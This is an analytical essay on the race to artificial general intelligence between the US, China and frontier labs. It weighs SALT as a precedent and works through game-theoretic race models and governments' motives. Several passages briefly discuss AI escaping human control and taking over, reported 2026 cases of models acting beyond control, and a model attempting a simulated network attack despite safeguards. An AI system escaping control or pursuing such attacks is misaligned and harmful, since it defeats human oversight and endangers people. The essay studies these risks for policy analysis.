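# The race to artificial general intelligence, and whether arms control offers a precedent for stopping it

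## The question, the parties and the terms

The race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a competition to build an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a skilled human. The main parties are the United States, China and a handful of companies in the two countries. In September 2026 some leaders of those companies said that development should slow down. AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* names Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI.

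Critics of proposals to stop, cap or slow AGI development usually reply that arms control offers no precedent. They are thinking mainly of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the negotiations of 1969 to 1979 in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their launchers for long-range nuclear missiles. Anyone judging such a proposal has to decide how much of that reply is right.

### The objection

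The strongest form of the reply is that nobody will stop first, that AGI is worth too much to forgo, and that SALT limited something quite different.

The claim that nobody will stop first rests on the prisoner's dilemma, where each party does better by continuing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both stopped. In *Can the world really control AI before it's too late?*, Oh applies this to AI developers, each of whom fears that a competitor will break any agreement and build a far more powerful model. Governments also distrust each other. According to Oh, the Trump administration argues that slowing down would give China a chance to catch up, while Beijing denounces the idea as a Cold War-style attempt to preserve American dominance.

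Some writers believe that the first country to build AGI could dominate the world. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports this view, though it argues against a race. It also cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of whom gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A government that accepts even part of this will see a halt as giving up economic growth as well as military power.

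SALT dealt with weapons that governments owned and satellites could count. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites two differences that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison draw between nuclear weapons and AI. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, which are physical objects that need large installations, while private companies lead in AI, which is digital. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks that slowing the race could be even harder than negotiating Cold War nuclear treaties.

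A critic could prove one of these claims without proving the others. The lack of a precedent does not make a halt impossible, because an agreement can be the first of its kind. Even a perfect precedent would not help if one party valued AGI more than anything its rivals could offer.

### What the terms mean

Definitions of AGI differ in how much ability they require. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, says the term generally refers to AI with human-level cognitive abilities. Rendall and colleagues set a higher standard, requiring performance on most cognitive tasks at least equal to that of the most competent humans. The difference would matter in a negotiation because, if the standard is low enough, AGI already exists, as a few researchers maintain, and a promise not to build it would come too late. Superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best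 humans in nearly every field. Since 2026, US officials have also used "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so an official text with the phrase in its title may have little to do with such a system.

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity behind AI models, or the amount of calculation they perform. Developers use it to train models and to run them. In training, computers produce a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model performs well on large amounts of data. Running a model means using the finished parameters to answer a question or carry out a task. A company that stopped training could still sell access to its existing models and use them for research, including research on new models.

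A halt stops the training of more capable models. A cap sets a ceiling, for instance on the compute used in one training run, and allows anything below it. Pacing slows development without stopping it. A confidence-building measure, such as a hotline or a duty to notify, reduces misunderstanding without limiting any capability. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* likewise distinguishes transparency and cooperation from agreed limits and reductions.

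Amodei's proposals, as AP summarises them, show why these distinctions are useful. Independent evaluators with offices, badges and company laptops inside the laboratories would not limit anything by themselves. A "speed limit" on models that develop improved versions of themselves would be pacing. He also suggests that governments ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons, which would restrict how people use models but not how capable the models may become. He thinks such a ban is the most feasible agreement and that the speed limit would be much harder to achieve. None of these proposals is a halt, so an argument against a halt, such as that no government would give up AGI for good, may not apply to any of them.

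Arms control is a wider idea than disarmament. The most widely used definition comes from *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) by Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, and Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) compares it with other definitions of the time. Schelling and Halperin held that military relations between potential enemies also contain "strong elements of mutual interest". They named three such interests: avoiding a war that neither side wants, minimising the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the scope and violence of war if it comes.

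That list does not include having fewer weapons. *The Future of Arms Control*, an article from the same period, leaves open whether arms levels have to fall. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, treats cooperation with an enemy as a possible way to improve one's military posture. Kissinger went further and wanted both sides to develop retaliatory forces that no attack could destroy.

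By this definition, an agreement on military AI could count as arms control if it made war less likely or the competition less dangerous, even if both sides kept building more capable models. Donald Brennan, who edited another founding volume of 1961, held that controls must remove more hazard than they introduce, a test that also applies well to AI. The parties would have to enforce the agreement themselves. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) points out that no outside authority can force a state to comply with an arms-control agreement, so states generally rely on reciprocity.

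### "Arms race" or "technology race"

Politicians often speak of an AI arms race, but scholars who compare AI with nuclear weapons tend to avoid the term for AI as a whole. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw on the nuclear domain for lessons in AI governance, reports that scholars avoid it because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy, like electricity, and not a specific weapon system. They often prefer "technology race". Hatz describes a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues that combines the security dilemma of a nuclear arms race, in which the steps one side takes for its own safety alarm the other, with features of a patent race, such as uncertainty and the advantage of moving first. Scholars do accept that a technology race can include an arms race in military applications.

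The choice of label affects policy. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) traces how American politicians use the arms-race framing to argue against regulation. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing in 2025, said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests that the race framing may be more rhetoric than reality. Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but that the belief that the first to reach it could take over the world might set off a real arms race.

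"Arms race" fits best for AGI and superintelligence. If the first state to build such a system could use it to disarm its rivals, the system would be a weapon, even if it had other uses. "Technology race" is more accurate for the models that companies sell today, and it better reflects who a limit would affect. Limiting a general-purpose technology would restrict nearly every industry, whereas limiting missiles mainly restricts the armed forces. Partly for these reasons, *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, since treaties work best when inspectors can tell military from civilian uses and the technology is not widely built into other things.

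### The parties and the distance between them

The United States and China hold most of the world's AI computing capacity. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share at roughly 75 percent, the Chinese share at 15 percent and the European Union's at about 5 percent. Those shares would give the United States five times China's capacity, although Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), says roughly seven times. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models of their time. The American ones include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. AP's *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026) lists Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba as their main Chinese competitors.

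How far behind the Chinese companies are depends on the measure. In time, the lag is about six to nine months. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, examined DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model, released in June, comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December. In November, Wang estimated the lag at six to nine months.

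American models lead Chinese ones only slightly on test scores. Stanford's AI Index found the best American model 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026 and called the gap "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, in The Straits Times, cites Bloomberg Intelligence figures showing that the lead fell from 15 percent earlier in the year to 3 percent in October. The 3 percent figure comes from LiveBench, a general reasoning test on which DeepSeek's best score was 81.1 and Anthropic's was 83.4.

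Both sets of figures can be right, because some public tests no longer distinguish good models from better ones. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the same benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent and Mythos Preview 92.9. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites software tools in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and Mythos Preview 80.1. On the science questions alone, the two models look almost equal. CAISI is not a disinterested judge, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says it probably has a political agenda. CAISI reported a widening gap in spring 2026, while the independent Artificial Analysis index showed a roughly constant one, but both showed China behind.

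Models' rankings change faster than their lags behind the leader. Artificial Analysis ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3 third in July, and AP reports that it had fallen to ninth by mid-September. In late October, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth, three points behind the best American model (박, 2026, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*).

The lag matters most for unilateral restraint, in which one party slows down while its rivals carry on. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Amodei's warning that if American companies slow by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. By Wang's figures, a one-year American halt would turn a lead of six to nine months into a deficit of three to six months, if Chinese developers kept up their pace without new American models to learn from. It is uncertain whether they could. The US government accuses Chinese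 companies of extracting capabilities from American models, and China denies it. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would allow a slowdown, and nobody had a clear answer.

Several of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download their parameters and run them on their own machines. Closed models, by contrast, are available only through a service that the developer controls. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so it would stay in circulation after a halt. The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones therefore roughly shows how soon a frontier ability becomes available to everyone. GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, was about six months behind closed models overall and about four months behind in cyber security, where CAISI found it similar to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 of February 2026.

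Kimi K3 followed in July. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that it tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the text ranking of the comparison site Arena. Government testers found it much weaker than the best American models at hacking. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. In 41 exploit tasks, it never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

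### Why anyone proposes a halt

The case for a halt rests on loss of control, misuse and the speed at which AI may come to improve itself. Rendall and colleagues argue that a superintelligence might escape human control and take charge, in which case the country that built it first would suffer along with everyone else. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, puts the chance that advanced AI ends humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20 percent, though this is a personal judgement. Such fears grew in 2026 after cases, noted by Oh, of advanced models behaving beyond human control. Misuse does not require superintelligence. A model might help a small group design a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and open-weight releases would make that help widely available within months. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces their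 successors, makes both dangers more urgent. The Decoder reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers have all said their models already speed up their research. If each generation shortens the work on the next, people have less time to notice and correct mistakes. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas must still pass through procurement, production and everyday practice, though this argument applies better to the economy than to software.

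Judging a proposal to stop the race first requires knowing what kind of race it is, which determines whether anyone gains by stopping alone, and what governments and companies would each lose. The next questions are how AGI compares with a nuclear arsenal, what SALT's record shows, and whether the conditions behind SALT hold for AI or other agreements offer a closer model. The practical choices of what to limit, how to check it, and what rivals could agree on without limiting anything depend on the answers.

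## Working out what kind of race it is

Whether a party gains by stopping depends on how it values each possible outcome. Game theorists show these values in a payoff table, which gives each player a score for every combination of choices. A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only its own choice. In the three tables below, players A and B each choose between racing and restraint. Only the scores differ, but mutual restraint is not an equilibrium in one table and is the only equilibrium in another.

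### Three tables for the same race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, oppose racing, but they start from the scores they think its supporters assume. Each side scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while its rival races. These scores make the race a prisoner's dilemma.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
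|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. The only equilibrium is for both to race, although both would prefer that neither did. A bare promise to stop wouldn't change this, because each side does better by breaking it.

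The stag hunt takes its name from Rousseau's hunters, who can bring down a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the AI race looks like a stag hunt once states take the dangers of racing and the benefits of cooperation into account. In their final table, mutual restraint is worth 5, racing alone 3, and mutual racing 1.

| Stag hunt | B restrains | B races |
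|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This table has two equilibria in which each player makes a definite choice, mutual restraint and mutual racing. A's best choice now depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks B will choose restraint with probability p, restraint is worth 5p to A and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), so restraint is better whenever p is above one third. The exact threshold means little, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend only the order of the scores to matter. But in any stag hunt, a player who is confident enough that the other side will choose restraint serves its own interests by doing the same, and inspections can provide that confidence.

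The stag hunt scores already allow for some risk that AGI escapes control, but racing is still the better reply to a rival that races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum remark that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory, but they draw no table in which racing is the worse choice whatever the rival does. One such table keeps the prisoner's dilemma scores for cases in which the system stays under control and gives both players −4 if it escapes. Suppose that a lone racer, who has time to take some care, loses control half the time, and that two rivals in a hurry always do. The lone racer then averages 0, halfway between 4 and −4, while its restrained rival averages −2. Two racers get −4 each.

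| Race without a winner | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | −2, 0 |
| A races | 0, −2 | −4, −4 |

Each government now does better by stopping, whether or not its rival stops, so the only equilibrium is for both to stop.

That result requires the second racer to add a lot of risk. If the system instead escapes 90 percent of the time whether one side races or both do, then against a racing rival A scores −3.6 by holding back and −3.4 by racing. A therefore races too, and the game becomes a stag hunt again. If a lone racer creates a 50 percent risk of escape, A does better by joining unless that raises the risk above two thirds. A state can therefore believe that AGI is extremely dangerous and still have a selfish reason to join a race that it can't prevent.

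The score for disaster matters as much as its probability. If disaster scores −4, racing alone beats mutual restraint as long as the chance of losing control is below 12.5 percent, but if it scores −40, the threshold falls to about 2 percent. Two governments that agree on the risk may still be playing different games if one thinks a rival's victory would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe.

### What evidence would tell them apart

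The kind of race depends partly on how much care helps developers keep control of their models. If models escape control mainly in hurried projects, each extra racer makes matters worse, and the table for the race without a winner applies. If careful projects fail as well, restraint by one side achieves little, and only a joint halt would help. If methods of control keep working as models become more capable, nobody has reason to stop for fear of losing control, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes more plausible.

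The prisoner's dilemma also requires a prize that the winner can keep. Supporters of racing expect AGI to bring a decisive strategic advantage, enough power to dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would be enough. On an imagined scale of capability, they suggest, a state at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Rivals can also steal models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies in 2025 at level 2 or 3 on a common five-level scale of security, where level 5 can withstand the best-resourced states. A lead of six to nine months, like the American one over China, would then be worth rather little. This argument weakens if AI systems start improving their successors so quickly that a short lead in time becomes a large lead in capability.

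The last thing to check is whether the rival is racing at all. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and many developers published their models' parameters. These signs are useful because they can change. A state that took over its laboratories, stopped its researchers from leaving and ended open releases would seem much more likely to be racing.

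Such signs are hard to read because of the security dilemma, in which one state's precautions alarm its rival, and the rival's response seems to prove that the first state was right to worry. In a stag hunt, a government that acts on the assumption that its rival is racing can therefore push both sides from restraint into racing, even though neither wanted to race. AI makes the problem worse, as Rendall and colleagues explain, because measurements of its capabilities are imprecise and the two sides may disagree about who is ahead.

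### *Racing to the Precipice*

A party that races also has to decide how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that decision. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ (mu), with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

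A team can gain at most one point by dropping all precautions. When µ is large, differences in skill usually outweigh that point, and when µ is small, cutting corners decides the race. There are n teams, and each values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

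The equilibrium depends on what the teams know:

- **No information.** No team knows any capability, even its own, so all choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/n. A tiny cut in safety, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more than losing. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance at s = µ/(en), or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − s.
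- **Private information.** Each team knows only its own capability, x. Strong teams expect to win and can afford to be careful, while weak teams gamble. The equilibrium is s = x/(en − e + 1), again with a ceiling of 1. The average risk is 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if µ is below en − e + 1, and (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) otherwise.
- **Public information.** Every team knows every capability, and what matters is the gap Δ (delta) between the best two. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is then also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. Overtaking stops paying when the leader chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if the gap is larger than e. The average risk is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)), plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) if µ is above e.

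If two bitter enemies race with no information (n = 2, e = 1 and µ = 2), each chooses a safety level of s = 2/(1 × 2) = 1, and there is no risk. With private information, each sets its safety at half its capability, and the average risk is 2²/(3 × 2²), or 33 percent. With public information, the average risk is 1 − 2/3 + 1/12, or 42 percent.

Making capabilities public raises the risk of disaster when the teams are close and lowers it when one is far ahead. Suppose the teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2. With private information, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.75, wins, and causes a disaster 25 percent of the time. If both capabilities are public, it sees that its rival is only 0.3 behind and cuts its safety level to 0.3, which raises the risk to 70 percent. If the capabilities are instead 1.8 and 0.5, the stronger team runs a 10 percent risk with private information and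 none with public information.

When µ is large, close races account for most of the average risk. With private information, the winner takes big risks only if its own capability is low, which means all the other teams must be weak too. The probability of this falls in proportion to 1/µⁿ. With public information, one strong runner-up is enough to make the leader hurry, and the probability of this falls only in proportion to 1/µ.

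The same formulas show the effects of enmity and of the number of teams:

| Case | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Halving the enmity almost halves the risk when the teams have information. Going from two teams to five greatly increases the risk in this example, but extra teams can slightly reduce it when information is private and µ is high, because a weak team is then less likely to win. The last row is an exception to the rule about information, because public information is safer than private when enmity is low and the teams differ little in skill.

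Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, merging projects and favouring technical approaches in which recklessness gains little. In 2013 they thought AI research was close to the no-information case, because nobody knew how hard AI would be. By 2026, government testers and independent rankings were comparing American and Chinese models within months of release, so the race had moved towards public information, at least for released models. Information about unreleased models remains partly private.

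The model can't be used to decide whether to halt the race, because every team in it has to compete. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might agree to leave a dangerous equilibrium, but they don't model such an agreement. The percentages also depend on made-up values of e and µ, so only the direction of each effect applies to real races.

### What later models add

In *Racing to the Precipice* the team with the best score always wins, but real research also depends on luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds a number, m, that sets how much the scores affect who wins. At m = 0 the winner is random, and as m grows the team with the better score becomes certain to win. A team that leads by 0.3 wins 57 percent of the time if m is 1, and 82 percent if m is 5.

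Risk usually rises with decisiveness, since competitors have little reason to sacrifice safety for progress that hardly affects the result. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. In a simulation with high enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues found public information riskier than private information only when m was above 6. In less decisive races, close rivals who can see each other have less reason to cut safety, and a distant laggard can still see that gambling is pointless. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information therefore applies best to the last stage of a race, when everyone knows what remains to be done. Hype is also dangerous, because governments that wrongly believe a little more speed will decide everything will cut safety for no benefit.

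The missile race of the 1950s shows the danger of hidden capabilities. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States began a rapid build-up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that honest disclosure might have prevented the race. Perhaps it would have, but better information wasn't enough to stop the race once it had begun. Even after learning that it was ahead, the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

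Emery-Xu and colleagues use the space race as an example of openness making matters worse. The United States had given its satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and launched its own satellite four months later. The researchers chose their cases to illustrate their model, so the cases can't also test it.

In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider an extension in which the risk depends on the loser's safety level too. Both sides then take less care, because neither gets the full benefit of its own precautions. This extension fits AI particularly well, since a runner-up's AI could escape control as easily as the winner's. The basic model therefore probably understates the danger.

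*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models a race over time. Two states gradually learn about a technology, and in each period they can deploy it or wait until they understand it better. More powerful versions are more likely to win and to cause a shared disaster.

In the draft, the effect of a close race depends on how hostile the rivals are and how capable the laggard is, though the paper is sometimes cited, and Hatz summarises it, as showing the danger of closely matched rivals. A weak or only moderately hostile laggard waits, so the danger rises if it catches up. A very hostile laggard with a usable technology may gamble because it expects to lose otherwise. Catching up would make this laggard more careful, so a close race would be safer than an unequal one. Stafford and colleagues compare the laggard to a runner who is too far behind to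 win fairly but close enough to win by cutting a corner.

In late 2026, China is some months behind and able to build strong models, so it could be such a laggard if it is hostile enough to the United States. Stafford and colleagues caution against concluding that anyone should help it catch up. They think reducing enmity may work better, since lower enmity never increases the risk in their model. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) considers a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

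Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can backfire. In one simulation with low enmity, both states deploy their most powerful version when its risk of causing a disaster is below about 17 percent. Between 17 and 20 percent the laggard holds back, and above 20 percent the leader waits too. Cutting the risk from 21 percent to just under 17 would lead both states to deploy and increase the overall chance of disaster, though further cuts would reduce it again. The effect is weaker between bitter enemies, who may deploy the dangerous version anyway. Partial progress on AI safety therefore doesn't automatically make a halt less necessary, because developers may respond by going faster.

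### Is racing irrational for a selfish state?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum claim that racing is in nobody's interest, even if a state cares only about itself. Even if AGI is close and controlling it would bring domination, they argue, the winner would face separate dangers: an AI that takes over, a small group that misuses the technology, a rival that attacks while it still can, a series of shocks that makes society break down, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. Aligning AI (making it act as its developers intend) removes only the first. Dealing with the others requires laws, agreements and changes in institutions, which take more time than a race allows.

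A race would also hamper the technical work. If it doubled the pace of development, researchers would have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaced it. Tests for dangerous capabilities would lose much of their value, because a test helps only if the developer can stop when a model fails it.

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, likewise calls the race self-defeating. If the first state to build superintelligence can dominate the rest, as the race's supporters assume, the rest have a reason to attack before it finishes. A larger expected advantage makes it more dangerous to be seen in the lead. Katja Grace's essay *AI is not an arms race* (2023), which Rendall and colleagues cite on the loss of control, similarly argues that the winner of an ordinary arms race at least ends up with the weapons, whereas in this race the AI itself may win. *Mutually Assured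 Deregulation* adds that a lead lasting only months isn't worth a permanent sacrifice of safety.

These arguments are strong against a reckless sprint, but they do less to show that a state should stop, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's own tables show. They first account for the dangers by lowering the score for mutual racing from 2 to 1. The result is still a prisoner's dilemma, because 1 beats the 0 for restraint against a racing rival. They reach the stag hunt only after two more changes. They lower the score for racing alone from 4 to 3, since a lone racer may fail to dominate its rivals or lose control of its AI, and then raise the score for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, since cooperation would bring further benefits. Someone who rejects those two changes can agree that a race between two rivals would be very dangerous and still choose to race.

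They also decline to say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They consider that case unrealistic, because no state is certain to race and restraint by one side makes the other less likely to do so. They place their hopes in enforceable agreements and, more hesitantly, in deterrence. Their point about restraint is fair, but it is little help to a government that has already concluded its rival won't stop.

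A state that doubts the danger can rationally prefer racing alone to mutual restraint. If it puts the chance of losing control at 5 percent and scores a disaster at −4, racing alone is worth 3.6 to it, compared with 3 for mutual restraint. It may also expect to control AGI because alignment research needs advanced models to study, and because such models may do much of that research themselves. On this view, slowing AI would also slow the safety work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may be true of the technical work, but not of the political and social work.

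The two sides are likely to disagree about which kind of race they are in, which makes matters worse. Suppose A believes that it is in a prisoner's dilemma and B believes that it is in a stag hunt. A races whatever B does, and B sees this and races too, even though it would prefer mutual restraint. If B instead believes that it is in a race without a winner, it stops alone and A carries on. That leaves AGI to the side that takes the danger less seriously, which is what critics of unilateral restraint fear.

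A proposal to stop therefore has to change the more confident party's beliefs or payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a penalty of between 1 and 2 points for racing would turn the game into a stag hunt, and a penalty over 2 would make restraint the best choice whatever the other side did.

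## What a government would give up by stopping

Governments that refuse to stop usually give several reasons at once. A state may expect to lose military advantage, economic growth, intelligence and cyber capability, prestige, and protection against a rival that cheats. The scores in the payoff tables reflect these losses, so anyone proposing a halt needs to know which of them a government acts on. A reason drives policy if the government makes sacrifices for it or changes course when the facts behind it change, but not if officials could drop it from their speeches without changing anything they do.

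Most of the losses depend on whether the rival stops too. Military strength, hacking ability and prestige are relative, so a joint halt would leave today's gaps roughly as they are, which suits the leader better than the follower. But a country that stops would give up the economic growth from better models whatever its rival does.

### Five possible losses

The military argument against stopping is strongest if AGI would let its owner disarm a nuclear power. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that it would. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues commissioned by the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, he argues that AGI would provide neither a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear opponent nor a perfect defence. Nobody could test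 such an attack under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, randomise its routines, keep critical computers off networks or find other ways to deliver its warheads. Even a state with an enormous lead in wealth and conventional forces could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If Fearon is right, a nuclear power that stops would lose some military advantages but not its basic security.

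Leaders may not believe him, however. In the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that stability depends on what decision-makers expect the technology to do. A government that thinks its rival will soon be able to launch a disarming strike may attack first, even if such a strike is impossible. We can judge whether the military motive drives policy by what a government denies its rival and what it gives up to do so. The United States blocks chip sales that American companies would like to make, so it puts security ahead of at least that revenue. General appeals to national security are much weaker evidence, since officials can make them for almost any policy.

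President Trump stressed economic growth in his speech in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* quotes his claim that AI is "unleashing extraordinary prosperity and growth". A halt to training would not end all of that growth, because companies could keep finding uses for the models they already have. A government that cared mainly about growth should therefore be willing to discuss a cap set above today's models. If it refuses even that, it either has another motive or expects later models to be worth far more than present ones.

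China appears more open to such a cap. Scott Kennedy, an expert on the Chinese economy, told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that the United States concentrates on achieving AGI, while China concentrates on spreading AI through manufacturing, robotics and the rest of its economy. A cap on the most powerful models would interfere relatively little with that strategy. But Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under President Biden, says that China's lag is not a strategic choice, and that the heads of its top laboratories have complained about a shortage of compute. If he is right, a Chinese government with more chips might value AGI much as the American one does.

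Intelligence and cyber capability are the clearest case of a motive that changed policy. The Trump administration had shown little interest in continuing Biden's talks with China about AI. It reconsidered in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model that many in government and industry regarded as an unprecedented cyberweapon. Within weeks, the Los Angeles Times reported, American officials were quietly exploring an emergency channel with Beijing. This change in conduct is better evidence of the motive than any speech. But the government moved towards talks rather than a halt, and a state that fears such a tool in a rival's hands also has a reason to keep its own.

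Prestige is harder to separate from the other motives. Trump told the APEC leaders that Americans "just invented SI", his abbreviation for super intelligence. China has founded a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization and brought participants from 37 countries to a workshop in Beijing, according to Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value* (2026). It can win such prestige with ordinary models. If a government spent heavily to reach AGI first but cared little about what it could then do with it, prestige would be driving its policy. Neither government's statements in 2026 suggest this, so prestige probably adds to the enthusiasm without determining the policy.

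Finally, a government that stopped developing AI would lose its protection against a rival that cheats, and would have to trust its inspectors instead. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment, described to the Los Angeles Times an American suspicion that China's talk of AI applications may be cover for a secret AGI programme "in the mountains somewhere". Asking a government what evidence would satisfy it tests whether fear of cheating is its real motive for continuing. If it can name the inspections that would let it stop, negotiators can work on the problem. If no inspection would ever be enough, the real motive is probably one of the others.

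Governments could also reduce the fear of cheating without racing, by using three methods that Mueller describes for discouraging a rival from attacking an AGI project. A state can harden or hide its facilities so that an attack seems likely to fail. It can threaten to retaliate, though this works badly against sabotage or hacking, where the victim may not know who was responsible. Or it can make the existing situation more attractive to the rival, for instance by sharing information or technology. Hiding facilities makes verification harder, however, because it conceals them from inspectors too.

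### What Washington has said

Trump first responded to the calls for a slowdown on 13 September, the day after Amodei published an essay asking the whole industry for one. He said the United States led China and should stay ahead. He also accepted that the government could set guardrails, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國外交部：散播人工智能威脅敘事不符合任何一方利益* (2026), but thought negative forces were stirring up an issue that did not deserve it. Nine days later, at the United Nations, he rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

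Trump repeated both parts of this position in a speech in Shenzhen, reported in News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," he said, using "SI" to mean AI in general, and he added that the United States would not allow it. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said that it had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

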